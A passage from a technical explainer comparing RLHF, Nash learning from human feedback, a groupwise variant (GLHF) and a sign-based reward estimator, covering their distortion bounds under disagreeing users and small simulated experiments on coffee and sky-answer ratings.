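Rearranging gives U(π_best) ≤ κ·U(π_NLHF). Gölz and colleagues thus prove that NLHF's distortion is at most κ, and no method with one comparison per user can improve on this bound. The bound is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10.

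The proof uses the KL limit only to show that the set of allowed policies is closed and convex, so a chi-squared limit would work too. The proof also covers NLHF with a KL penalty, which subtracts λ·KL from each player's payoff. The resulting policy has at least 1/κ of the average utility of any policy that is no further from π_ref in KL.

NLHF can still do as badly as the bound allows. In the population used to prove the general lower bound, each response wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other response. Every policy is therefore an equilibrium, including those that never give the best response.

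### How μ returns with finite data

The comparison distribution μ does not appear in this proof. It affects how often raters see a pair, but not how often users prefer one response to the other. NLHF can learn each win rate separately, so it does not have to trade off accuracy between pairs as RLHF does. The guarantee still holds if the developer draws pairs from a joint distribution ν, provided every pair has positive probability. The chain of responses that makes RLHF's distortion unbounded therefore cannot make NLHF's distortion unbounded.

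In the three-response example with β = 5 and a 2.5% minority, RLHF ranks b above a because b beats c slightly more often than a does. NLHF also uses the direct comparison between a and b, which a wins 71% of the time. Suppose comparisons almost always involve c, the KL budget is log 2, and π_ref(c) is one in a million. With unlimited data, NLHF outputs response a 97% of the time, and the best policy within the KL budget has 1.03 times NLHF's average utility, compared with 1.3 times RLHF's. As π_ref(c) approaches zero, this ratio falls to 1 for NLHF and rises to 7.8 for RLHF.

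With limited data, μ matters again. Two independent draws produce the pair x and y with probability 2μ(x)μ(y), so the rarest pair can have a probability of order μ_min², where μ_min is the probability of the rarest response. For n users who each make one comparison among m responses, Gölz and colleagues show that NLHF's average utility is at least U(π_best)/κ minus an error of order

(1/β)·(√(log(mn)/n)/μ_min + log(mn)/(n·μ_min²)).

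Halving μ_min roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. If μ produces c 1,000 times as often as a or b, only about one comparison in 500,000 is between a and b. The developer would need about 10 million comparisons to get 20 for that pair, roughly enough to show that a is better. With more data from this source, NLHF would eventually learn the right order, but RLHF would settle more firmly on the wrong one.

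### One policy for overlapping groups

NLHF's guarantee applies to the average user, and in the coffee experiment NLHF left several groups worse off than the untrained reference policy did. Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups that the developer names in advance, such as parents or coffee experts. The developer must know which groups each user belongs to during both training and use, for example from account settings or saved memory.

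If the groups do not overlap, the developer could run NLHF separately on each. But a parent who is also a coffee expert belongs to two groups and can receive only one policy. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies, many of them trained on little data.

The new algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps a policy and a weight for each group. It serves each user a weighted mixture of the policies of that user's groups. After each comparison it updates all of those groups, and the final policy is the average over all rounds of training. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every group at once, no single allowed policy beats the result among the group's members by an average margin of more than

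8√(RH/(ng)) + 8RH/(ng).

The margin is the share of wins minus the share of losses, and g is the group's share of users. H grows with τ and log(1/δ), but only logarithmically with the number of groups. As n grows, the linearization lemma implies that each group's distortion is at most κ relative to the best fixed policy for that group.

The factor R depends on how the developer chooses pairs. In what Brodkey and colleagues call passive sampling, all pairs are equally likely and R is m(m−1)/2. In active sampling, the developer compares a response from the current policy with one drawn uniformly from the rest, and R falls to m − 1. With m = 1,000 responses, R is 999 instead of 499,500. Active sampling saves comparisons because the developer needs only win rates against the current policy's responses to find a policy that beats it. However, raters must be available throughout training.

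Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the coffee ratings and on a second set, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Both tests used a KL budget of 0.5 and simulated choices that always followed the ratings. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained uniform policy | 1.12 | 1.74 |
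| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| GLHF with several groups, passive | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| GLHF with several groups, active | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Nearly all of the improvement over NLHF comes from using group membership. GLHF with a single group is barely better than NLHF, and active sampling adds little with so few responses. The improvement remains when choices are noisy. At β = 4, active GLHF reaches 1.09 for the coffees and 1.06 for the sky answers, while NLHF reaches 1.27 and 1.32.

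These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. With about 3,000 comparisons per coffee training run, the bound on the margin for the whole population is about 0.85, which would allow another policy to win 92% of its comparisons with GLHF's. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. The sky ratings all came from one language model, and neither study included RLHF.

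Brodkey and colleagues also prove a stronger bound for groups whose members largely agree. With unlimited data, the group's average utility falls short of its best fixed policy by at most

(κ − 1)·(average utility of each member's own favorite − average utility of the group's best fixed policy).

Suppose β = 4.6, and members would get 0.90 on average from their own favorites and 0.85 from the best fixed policy. The loss is then at most 0.07, for a distortion of about 1.09 instead of 2.34. The same bound applies to NLHF if the whole population is treated as one group. NLHF is therefore nearly optimal when most users share a favorite and the KL budget allows the policy to give it almost every time.

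### Keeping the reward model but changing its loss

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias take a less drastic approach in *The Sign Estimator*. They still fit one reward function to everybody's comparisons, but they choose the one that ranks the winner above the loser as often as possible:

r = argmax Σ_i sign(r(x_i) − r(y_i)), where x_i is the winner and y_i the loser.

RLHF's logistic loss also depends on how far apart the two rewards are, so minimizing it can put a rare pair in the wrong order. The sign estimator only has to order each pair correctly.

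Its guarantee requires users' utilities to be symmetric around the average. For every group that likes x relative to y more than average, an equally large group must like it less by the same amount. Let t be the average gap between x and y, multiplied by β, and let e be a user's deviation from it. Then x wins with probability

E[σ(t + e)].

This increases with t and equals 1/2 at t = 0 because σ(e) and σ(−e) add to one. So the response with the higher average utility wins more than half the time. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the estimator ranks that response higher in every pair that raters compare, whatever μ is.

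The paper states the symmetry condition for one response at a time, but the proof requires it for the difference between two responses' utilities. In the cyclic example, each response's utilities are symmetric around 0.5 and all the averages are equal, yet a beats b 61% of the time, so symmetry for each response separately is not enough.

Symmetry is a strong assumption when a few users have much more at stake than the rest. In the paper's opening example, 70% of users slightly prefer one response, while the other 30% strongly prefer the alternative. The first response wins just over half of the comparisons, so RLHF chooses it even though its average utility is far lower. The sign estimator and NLHF without a KL limit would make the same mistake. All three methods choose the majority winner when there are only two responses, so none would solve the problem of the Pell Grant chatbot.

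In the three-response example, the sign estimator correctly ranks c first, a second and b third for any μ, even though the population is not symmetric. But its loss does not determine the size of the reward gaps, which affects how much probability a KL-regularized policy moves to c. This matters less if utilities are linear in known features, because the estimator then recovers the average weights up to a single scale factor, which the developer can offset by changing λ.

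In the linear case, the error in the direction of the weights shrinks like n^(−1/3) with n comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many comparisons, instead of the usual four. The result requires raters to see pairs with small feature differences in every direction. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so the method replaces the sign function with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training.

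To test the method, they selected 200 digital twins (simulated people based on real survey answers) and had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each twin was to prefer one response to another. They fitted utilities to these estimates, treated those utilities as the truth, and simulated 200,000 comparisons. The table shows how each method's weights differed from the true average and how often the two disagreed about which response in a pair was better.

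| | RLHF | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true weights | 63° | 42° |
| Disagreement about the better response | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Disagreement with 12 times the original variance in preferences | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The simulated population did not have to be symmetric, so the method tolerates some violation of its main assumption. It also did better than an algorithm that used identities to sort users into two, three or five types. But the experiment measured errors in the reward function and did not train any policies, so it does not show how much users would gain.

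### The costs of win rates

Learning win rates takes much more data than learning scores. If raters make a million comparisons among 1,000 equally common responses, each response appears in about 2,000 comparisons, but each pair in only about two. A language model can produce far more than 1,000 responses, so NLHF needs a preference model to predict win rates for pairs that nobody compared.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* argues that such a model is "essentially invariant" to the data distribution because it takes both responses as input, while a reward model implicitly compares one response with its training data. This holds if the preference model can represent every win rate and raters compare every pair often enough. A preference model that can't represent every win rate will fit some pairs better than others, and which ones again depends on μ. In the earlier example with short,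 medium and long responses, a preference model that uses only the difference in length would overrate long responses, as the reward model did.

Finding the equilibrium takes additional computation because the best opponent changes whenever the policy does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the theory for the original method assumed a known preference model. Later work covers preference models that the developer must learn, either from fixed data or with new comparisons, but only when the model comes from a finite class. GLHF stores a probability for every response, group and round of training. This comes to about 73,000 numbers in the coffee study, but a language model has too many possible responses to list.

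NLHF may also need to randomize, for example when preferences form a cycle. Two users who ask the same question can then get very different kinds of answers. Language models already sample their responses, so randomizing is a smaller change for a chatbot than for a leaderboard, which needs a single winner. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether maximal lotteries would assess models more accurately than fitted Bradley–Terry scores do.

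If users share one true reward, RLHF can be the better method, because a win rate doesn't show how much better the winner is. The table gives an example with β = 10, a KL budget of 1 and unlimited data.

| Response | Utility | π_ref | RLHF | NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.989 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Good | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Excellent | 1 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Average utility of the policy | | 0.005 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

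The good response beats the ordinary one 98% of the time and the excellent response beats it nearly 100% of the time, so NLHF gains little win rate by using its KL budget on the excellent one. RLHF learns that the excellent response is worth two and a half times as much as the good one and finds the best allowed policy, which has 1.13 times NLHF's average utility. That ratio is well within the guarantee of 5.0.

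RLHF is also easier to repair than its worst case suggests, because adding some of the reference model's responses to the comparisons can be enough, as in the three-response example. Developers then keep their existing training pipeline and a single score for each response, which they can also use to filter data or select the best of several samples. NLHF has the largest advantage when users disagree, the developer cannot collect comparisons near π_ref, and the existing data still cover the pairs that matter. The theorems describe worst cases and the coffee and sky studies were small, so they do not show how much a deployed language model would gain from NLHF.
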